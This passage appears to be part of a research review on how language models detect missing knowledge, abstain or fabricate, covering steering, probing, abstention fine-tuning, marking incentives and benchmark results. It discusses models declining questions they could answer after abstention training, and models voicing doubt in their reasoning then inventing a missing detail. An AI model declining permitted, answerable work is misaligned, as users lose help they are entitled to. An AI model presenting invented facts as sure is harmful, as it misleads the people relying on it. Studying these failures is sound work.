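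In one test, the researchers asked when the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, last had a no-hitter. The unmodified model recognised that there was no such team. After the researchers subtracted the direction for missing knowledge, the model wrote in its reasoning that the team played in the American Association and gave June 15th, 2023 as the date. The intervention may therefore have changed whether the model detected that the team did not exist, as well as whether it declined to answer. But a model that has begun to answer may also generate reasoning to support the answer, just as a model steered towards refusal described yoga as dangerous.

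Intervening on the direction for one cause sometimes changed the model's behaviour for another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction and asked who played a character invented for the test, the model named an actress who doesn't exist. The harm and missing-knowledge directions each affected behaviour for both other causes. The ambiguity direction affected responses to questions about unknown things but not refusals of harmful requests.

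At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between harm and missing knowledge, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random vectors in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. Even a small overlap can matter when the intervention is strong. At a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 units along the harm direction moves the activation about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction, and steering directly along that direction at similarly low strengths already had a noticeable effect. These cosines may understate the overlap because they compare vectors from different layers (17, 19 and 20).

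*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) found a much larger overlap. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four questions, with each set sharing a topic and a form, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" In each set, one question had an invented target, one had a real but sensitive target, and the other two were similar questions that a model should answer. The study covered Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that the researchers had further trained to decline. In these six models, the abstention and refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

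Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of the length of each direction lies along a common direction, but this follows from the cosine. If two vectors of length one have cosine $c$, the projection of each onto the line halfway between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

For a cosine of 0.75, the projection is 0.94. Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71, so a large projection is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

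The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Itai and colleagues used ordinary trivia to test missing knowledge and blatantly harmful requests to test refusal. Son and colleagues drew both kinds of question from mostly sensitive areas, including private data, forged documents and computer crime. A request for an invented person's phone number may still raise privacy concerns, so some of their abstentions could be partly safety refusals. They also kept only the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended, and reported the cosine at the layer where it was highest.

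They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish questions that the models declined from those they answered, using only the activations.

| Training questions | Accuracy on knowledge questions | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 94.7–96.2% | 58.0–63.1% |
| Safety | 80.5–86.3% | 81.6–86.1% |

*Ranges over six models, from Son and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%.*

A classifier trained on safety questions worked about as well on knowledge questions, but one trained on knowledge questions did not transfer as well to safety questions. Son and colleagues infer that a shared component first leads the model to decline, and later layers determine the reason. This fits their steering results, in which the parts specific to each direction changed the reason the model gave. A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the knowledge classifier may have relied on signs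 that a name was invented, which would not help it detect harm.

The two studies disagree about which kind of question is easier to detect. Itai and colleagues measured how well two groups of activations separate in Qwen3-4B. Separation peaked at 2.65 for harmful and harmless requests, but only at 1.15 for fictional and real names. Son and colleagues' classifiers did better on knowledge than on safety. Their safety questions differed from harmless ones by small edits, whereas Itai and colleagues used overtly criminal requests. How easy either kind looks to detect depends heavily on the examples, so these results don't show that harm is generally easier to detect than missing knowledge.

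### Detection without declining

A model may detect an unfamiliar name and still answer. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, examined this in Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They replaced the real names in statements about people, companies and products, such as where someone was born, with invented names from a similar background. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

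The researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell real names from invented ones by the model's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random real name and a random invented one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In models with more than 2 billion weights, the probes scored above 0.9, and they separated the names most clearly just before the middle layer.

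The models made little use of this information. A person who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could still give a vague but true answer, such as "Australia" or "his hometown". Pythia models overwhelmingly named a specific place, whether or not the person's name was real. Larger models assigned higher probability to specific completions than to correct general ones, even for invented names. Small models often assigned higher probability to general completions, perhaps because these use more common words.

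These base models' behaviour suggests that models learn to detect what they don't know during pre-training and learn to decline during fine-tuning. It is not evidence that abstention is hard to teach, because nobody had trained these models to abstain and the text they learned from usually gives specific details.

Ordinary chat training may not be enough to make a model abstain when its activations mark a name as unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish chat models from the Bielik family on famous names, real but obscure names and invented ones. Probes distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Unsupervised measures of the activations also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't depend on the invented names being odd. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes,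 two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, the models declined only twice and hedged once. Not all chat models, then, abstain by default as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

### A famous name and a missing fact

Nearly all these experiments rely on names that a model has seen rarely or never. Invented names are a reasonable substitute for rare ones, since *PhantomBench* found that models treat the two similarly. But a model can also lack a fact about someone famous, in which case a signal that the name is familiar is misleading.

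Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially weakened these known-name and known-answer features, the model eventually declined to name a paper. A plausible explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it knew the answer.

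The procedure that Ferrando and colleagues used to sort names could not reveal this kind of error. It classed a person as known if the model got at least two facts right, regardless of what else the model didn't know, and it discarded intermediate names, which removed many of the hardest cases. The team also looked separately for features that distinguished right answers from wrong ones when a chat model had chosen to answer. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the best such feature had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature is a general signal of uncertainty, but it is much less accurate than the signals for unfamiliar names in the probing studies.

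Brzezinka measured the gap between recognising athletes and getting the facts about them right. Each model answered a simple question about each of 42 famous Polish athletes five times, and a judge model graded the answers. The strict test counted an athlete only if all five answers were entirely correct. The lenient test allowed harmless omissions and answers that broke off early.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Athletes correct, strict test | Athletes correct, lenient test |
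|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

*Results from Brzezinka.*

Even the smallest model could distinguish these athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet it never gave five fully correct answers about any of them. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Larger models gave more correct answers, but the familiarity signal could hardly improve because it was already so strong in the smallest model.

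Activations predicted much less reliably whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but another scored below the level that Brzezinka set to rule out chance. The test covered only 42 athletes, so no single figure is very reliable. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning worked better than the unsupervised measures, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Some of the evidence that a fact is missing may therefore be easier to find by comparing answers than by examining activations before the model replies.

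Whether a model fabricates an answer may also depend on the kind of fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models fabricate more when a simple, general rule links subjects to plausible answers. An Italian-sounding name, for instance, may suggest a nationality even if the model has never encountered the person. If the proposal is right, the chance of fabrication could differ considerably between two questions about the same unfamiliar name.

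In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names as particular people. These percentages are based on the models' answers, so they don't show whether the models' activations distinguished invented names from real ones more accurately.

### How much of the contrast survives

In several small open models, abstention has a controlling direction, as refusal does. Researchers can make these models abstain or fabricate with the same kind of intervention that controls refusal, and the two directions partly overlap. If having a controlling direction makes refusal easy to train, it should make abstention easy to train too.

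A model can detect unfamiliar names without a separate record of every fact it lacks. A single feature in Gemma covers players, films, songs and cities. For such names, then, we can't infer that the boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't is hard to teach just because its knowledge is scattered. That inference is stronger for missing facts about famous people, where the general signal is unreliable and the model may need some access to the particular fact to find out whether it has it.

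Even there, the contrast with harm may be one of degree, since Zhao and colleagues found that models also fail to detect harm in some of the requests they accept. Questions about invented novels are best compared with openly criminal requests. Questions about famous people that ask for facts the model lacks are best compared with requests whose danger is hard to see, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

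Such a study would need pairs of questions about the same famous person, one that the model can answer and one that it can't. Itai and colleagues could use the same invented names for both models, but researchers using famous people would have to choose the pairs separately for each model. A developer training a model on such questions would face the same problem.

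## Training and testing models to admit ignorance

A developer who wants a model to abstain usually fine-tunes it on examples of abstaining. Because the right label depends on what the model knows, the developer has to question the model before writing these examples. The usual method has four steps:

1. Put every question in a training set to the model.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
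3. Keep the correct answer for the first group, and replace the answer with "I don't know" for the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

### An early version

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, applied an early form of this method to OpenLLaMA 3B and to LLaMA 7B and 13B. Their main version differs in step 3. Every training example keeps the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The reply is "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if not. A user can then discard the answers that the model marks as unsure. This version still trains the model on facts it lacks, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful, but a single pass through the data leaves little time to learn them. In a variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer, and later studies often use the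 name R-Tuning for that variant.

The most striking results came from questions that have no answer, because they contradict common sense or mention something invented.

| Test | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 87–97% | 2–18% | 9–24% |
| NEC | 96–99% | 1–21% | 2–7% |
| SelfAware (unanswerable part) | 91–97% | 5–35% | 17–28% |

*Share of unanswerable questions that three models declined, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.*

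The untrained and ordinarily trained models answered most of these questions even though their prompts allowed them to decline. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on all three tests, so the table can't show whether R-Tuning taught the models to choose when to decline.

Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On factual questions from subject areas covered in training, LLaMA 13B scored 94.4% after R-Tuning and 94.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was larger in new subject areas, at 77.3% against 64.1%. But LLaMA 7B did worse with R-Tuning in the new areas, scoring 74.6% against 78.1%. The gain in choosing which questions to answer was therefore much smaller and less consistent than the gain in declining to answer.

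They also tried labels that need no answer key. They put each question to the model ten times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give zero. Seven of one answer and three of another give about 0.61. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got the "unsure" label. This generally worked better than comparing one answer with the key, probably because ten attempts reveal more about a model than one does.

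### Labels that fit one model

The labels differ even between two models of the same size. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, Llama-3 8B got 66.2% of 87,622 training questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, right, and Qwen3 8B got 54.9%. At least 11% of the questions, or nearly 10,000, would therefore need a different label for each model. The real number is probably higher, since Qwen must also know some answers that Llama doesn't. Qwen did better on a set of science exam questions, by 81.6% to 72.5%, so Llama isn't better informed on every subject.

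Labels made for one model would still be right for another much of the time, because obscure facts tend to be obscure for every model. Zhang and colleagues put their training questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and measured the entropy of its answers. In 13 of 15 combinations of data set and model, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong.

The labels can also go out of date during training, as Li and colleagues' results showed. A developer could repeat the questioning partway through, but this would require another pass over the data.

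### The band near the boundary

A single answer is a poor guide to what a model knows, even at the time it is given. Suppose the model answers a question correctly six times out of ten. If step 1 samples only one answer, the question has a 60% chance of counting as known and a 40% chance of being labelled "I don't know". Two such questions can get opposite labels even though the model knows both equally well. Lucky guesses and answers that fail because of their format add further errors.

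*Purging the Gray Zone* introduces a method called GeoDe to remove these cases. The researchers first questioned the model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a linear probe to predict from its activations $x$ whether its answer would be right. The probe divides the activation space with a flat boundary, and

$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

is the distance of a question from that boundary, where $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learned. They then applied the probe to the remaining questions, kept the quarter with the largest distances, and fine-tuned on those. The side of the boundary determined the label. One version of GeoDe reads the activation just before the model answers, and the other reads it at the end of the answer.

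The distances did correlate with label quality. When the researchers divided the questions into ten groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, close to chance.

The reliability score for the trained models combines two measures. It reaches 100 only if a model still correctly answers every question it got right before training and declines every question it got wrong.

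| Method | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites "I don't know" | 48.8 | 63.2 |
| R-Tuning ("I don't know" variant) | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| GeoDe, activation before the answer | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| GeoDe, activation after the answer | 76.7 | 75.6 |

*Reliability scores on TriviaQA from Purging the Gray Zone.*

Most of the improvement over prompting comes from fine-tuning on the model's own right and wrong answers, and cleaning up the labels adds one to three points. When the researchers trained Qwen on the quarter of the questions nearest the boundary, where the labels are worst, it still scored 73.2. In these experiments, label noise explains only a small part of what abstention training fails to achieve.

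A simpler filter did nearly as well. It sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. With this filter, Qwen scored 76.2, between the scores for the two versions of GeoDe, so the evidence that the internal signal works better than repeated questioning is weak. Keeping only the most extreme 6% of the questions lowered the score to 68.1 because it left too little training data.

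Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, automated the questioning with a second model, which writes one question after another and learns to look for places where the entropy of the target model's answers changes sharply. The researchers still choose the entropy value that separates known from unknown. On a set of questions with and without known answers, an entropy rule identified 78% of the unanswerable ones but scored only 61% on the answerable ones. They worked with small, older models, so the exact figures matter less than the need to choose a cutoff on a continuous scale.

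### Answerable questions that trained models decline

Models trained to abstain also decline questions they could have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* shows this most directly in a reading test, where each question came with a text that contained the right answer. Without abstention training, the model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. With the second version of GeoDe, wrong answers fell to 9.2%, but right answers also fell to 55.8%, and the model declined the other 35%. With the first version, right answers fell to 51.5%, and the model lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided.

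The researchers also varied the mixture of training examples but kept the total at 20,000. Models trained on a larger share of examples with real answers gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The mixture therefore mainly affects how readily a model answers, much as the strength of steering affects how readily it refuses. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both unnecessary abstention and fabrication.

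Qwen still did worse on familiar subjects after GeoDe training. It declined about 94% of questions about invented entities but only 68% to 71% of questions with a false premise about familiar things. This agrees with the earlier finding that an unfamiliar name is much easier to detect from activations than a missing fact about a famous one.

### Facts a model holds but fails to produce

A model can fail to recall a fact it has stored, but the usual method treats a wrong answer as a sign that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts from failed recall by testing whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it can answer a question about it, with and without reasoning first.

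| Profile | Fact encoded | Answers without reasoning | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

*The five knowledge profiles of Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?; its definition of direct recall concerns answers without reasoning.*

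If a developer questions a model without letting it reason, four of these five profiles lead to the label "I don't know". The label is clearly right only for an encoding failure. If the model can recall a fact with thinking, training on the label teaches it to give up on a question it could have worked out. A recall failure is harder to judge. The model can't currently answer, so declining is better than inventing something, but the fact is in the weights and better post-training might make it accessible. The last two profiles in the table are also hard to tell apart from the outside when reasoning is off. Any test for encoding may miss some stored facts, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* acknowledges this about its own test.

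The boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't depends on how the developer asks and how much computation the model may use, as well as on what its weights contain. Phrasing and computation matter less to whether a model should refuse a request as harmful. The wording can hide the request's purpose, but extra reasoning doesn't usually turn a request the model should refuse into one it should answer.

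A model that can state a fact won't necessarily use it either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to pick the other. One illustration describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and gives a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because his name and relativity appear together so often.

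Hu and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on 2,925 such questions, using models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. In the version that depended most on recall, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of the errors even though they could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases, step 2 would have sorted the separate facts as known, and the model would still have fabricated an answer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how often associations appeared in pre-training, but their evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't show which association a model used internally.

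### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training produces fabrication for statistical reasons, and that developers fail to remove it because the tests they care about reward guessing. On this rival explanation, neither the storage of facts nor the labelling of examples is the main obstacle.

The statistical part compares producing statements with judging them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts a statement only when its probability is above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

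$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where the misjudgement rate comes from a test that mixes valid statements and errors equally, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at that threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't judge dates it never saw and must sometimes generate wrong ones. In the simplest case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their share is an estimate of how many facts the data missed altogether.

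The bound holds regardless of where in the weights the facts are stored. It also allows a model to make fewer errors after pre-training if its probabilities shift, for instance towards "I don't know". The second part of the argument is about why this happens too rarely.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than an abstention earns. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

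They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The preprint prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) The 60% guess now scores

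$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

so the model should decline. At 80% confidence it would score +0.2 and should answer.

Applying this rule to the reading test from *Purging the Gray Zone* shows how much scores depend on the marking rule. The models were not told about any penalty, so the calculation only marks the same answers differently.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, $t$ = 50% | Score, $t$ = 75% | Score, $t$ = 90% |
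|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 | **71.2** | 42.4 | −15.2 | −188.0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 27.2 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 25.6 | −45.2 |
| Labels from a probe, unfiltered | 67.3 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 67.3 | **54.3** | **28.3** | −49.7 |
| GeoDe, activation after the answer | 55.8 | 9.2 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 46.6 | 28.2 | **−27.0** |

*Points per 100 questions, calculated from the published results. The third row uses activations from before the answer. The best score in each column is in bold.*

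Under ordinary marking, the model that never abstains scores highest, so a developer who chose between these models by accuracy would discard the abstention training. At a threshold of 75%, that model scores lowest. At 90%, all four models score below zero, which is worse than a model that declined every question would score.

Safety tests create the opposite incentive, since a model passes by declining harmful requests. If developers train towards the tests they publish, they will reward refusal and penalise abstention. Refusal would then look easier to instil even if the two were equally easy to train.

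Kang and colleagues turned guesses into abstentions by changing the reward for abstaining, which gives the argument some experimental support. For commercial models, the argument rests on a proof about marking and a survey of ten tests. Nobody has changed how the main public tests are marked and observed how developers respond.

Better marking also can't give a model a signal it lacks. Yona and colleagues describe a model that has 60% confidence in every answer. It should decline every question at a threshold of 75% and answer every question at a threshold of 50%, but it can't separate its true answers from its errors at either threshold. The incentive explanation is strongest where the signal is good, as with invented names, and weaker for missing facts about famous people.

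### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention in released models. It tests 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. Some questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, ask about events after a model's training, depend on personal opinion or leave out essential information. For example, a user states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, as does any reply that avoids a definite answer.

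Models handled questions with no known answer fairly well but struggled with other kinds of questions. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often on average, although larger models usually hold more facts.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them abstain less. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary chat models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most heavily. Letting the models reason for longer generally made them worse at abstaining but more accurate on questions with answers. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite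 final answer. In those cases the model seems to have detected the problem, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

The developers of the open project Tülu 3 released the model after each stage of training, which helps identify the cause because researchers could measure what each stage changed. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, lowered abstention. The incentive explanation predicts this result, since the model earns no reward for recognising that a question can't be answered.

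Most of these questions, however, don't test a knowledge boundary in this report's sense. Knowing more about dogs, for example, wouldn't reveal this particular dog's weight. The results also depend on a language model that judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, which suggests that the problem is partly due to which replies models treat as suitable. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

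### Fourteen models on questions beyond their knowledge

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, came closer to testing the knowledge boundary. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented entities, events after a model's training, real but obscure facts, and documents with the crucial detail blacked out. In August 2026 they put the questions to commercial and open models with search and reasoning switched off, and analysed 14 of the models. Their main score combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids an unhedged false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

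| Model | Declined or hedged | Right, unhedged | Wrong, unhedged | Confidence match (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 9.0% | 54.4% | 0.36 |
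| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.30 |

*Eight of the 14 models, with percentages calculated from the scores of Şenol and colleagues.*

If only unhedged right answers counted, GPT-4o would rank first of the 14 models and Claude 4.5 Haiku last. But GPT-4o also gave more than four times as many unhedged wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku. The panel therefore contains a real example of the reversal that Kalai and colleagues describe.

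It also contains evidence against a simple version of their explanation. Every developer faces much the same public tests, but the four Claude models declined or hedged on 82% of the questions on average, compared with 41% for the other ten models. Public tests may push models towards guessing, but they don't lead every developer to the same result. A high rate of abstention doesn't require the newest or most capable model either, since Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the four, declined or hedged about as often as any model in the panel. Differences in training are the most obvious explanation, although the scores don't show which part of training was responsible.

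The size of the gap is uncertain because the fixed rules used to sort the replies missed many cases of holding back, especially hedges. Two people independently sorted a sample of 560 replies and agreed closely. Compared with their labels, the rules understated the overall rate of holding back by about 14 percentage points, and by less for the Claude models. Correcting for that difference would reduce the gap from 41 points to roughly 29. The same four models ranked highest under the human labels, but in a different order.

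To check whether poor reading caused the low scores, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing detail in 259 of the documents and asked the same questions again. The models answered 99.2% correctly, and no model made more than five errors. In 95.8% of the pairs, a model declined to answer when the detail was missing and answered correctly when it was present. GPT-5.4-mini answered every restored question correctly, although it came twelfth of 14 in the main ranking.

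These models can usually say that an answer is unavailable when a document visibly lacks it, so their fabrications about invented entities don't come from a general inability to decline. Questions about invented entities must somehow fail to trigger that response. A blacked-out word is an unusually obvious cue, though, and a model's performance on the documents was a poor predictor of its performance on the other questions. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of 14 on the documents and tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented entities.

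The other three groups have no such pairs. A model that declined every question about people, events and obscure facts would do very well on the first two parts of the score, so a high score may partly reflect declining questions the model could have answered. The models answered 23.6% of the obscure questions correctly and without hedging, so they could recall some of these facts.

Progress over time is also hard to judge. In each of four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer one scored higher, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few for even a consistent improvement to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The comparison also leaves out several recent models, some because their developers don't let users switch reasoning off. *AbstentionBench* predates 2026, so neither study measures how a 2026 model abstains when it can reason first.

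### What a rate can reveal about mechanism

Several mechanisms can produce the same abstention rate. A model that fabricates half the time may lack a signal that the fact is missing, have the signal but not connect it to a refusal to answer, or have learned that users prefer guesses and tests reward them. The hidden instructions that a company adds to its product can also change the rate without changing the weights. Paired questions, such as the documents with and without the missing detail, narrow the possibilities, but separating them fully requires access to the activations, as in the experiments on small open models.

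Neither *AbstentionBench* nor the study by Şenol and colleagues was designed to measure refusal of harmful requests, so their results can't show that these models abstain less reliably than they refuse. Comparing both rates for one model would help, provided that the comparison also included how often the model refuses and how often it abstains when it should have answered. Choosing easier questions could still make either behaviour look better. A model that refuses 99% of openly criminal requests and declines 60% of questions about obscure people may be equally good at both, if the questions about obscure people are closer to the limit of what it can detect.
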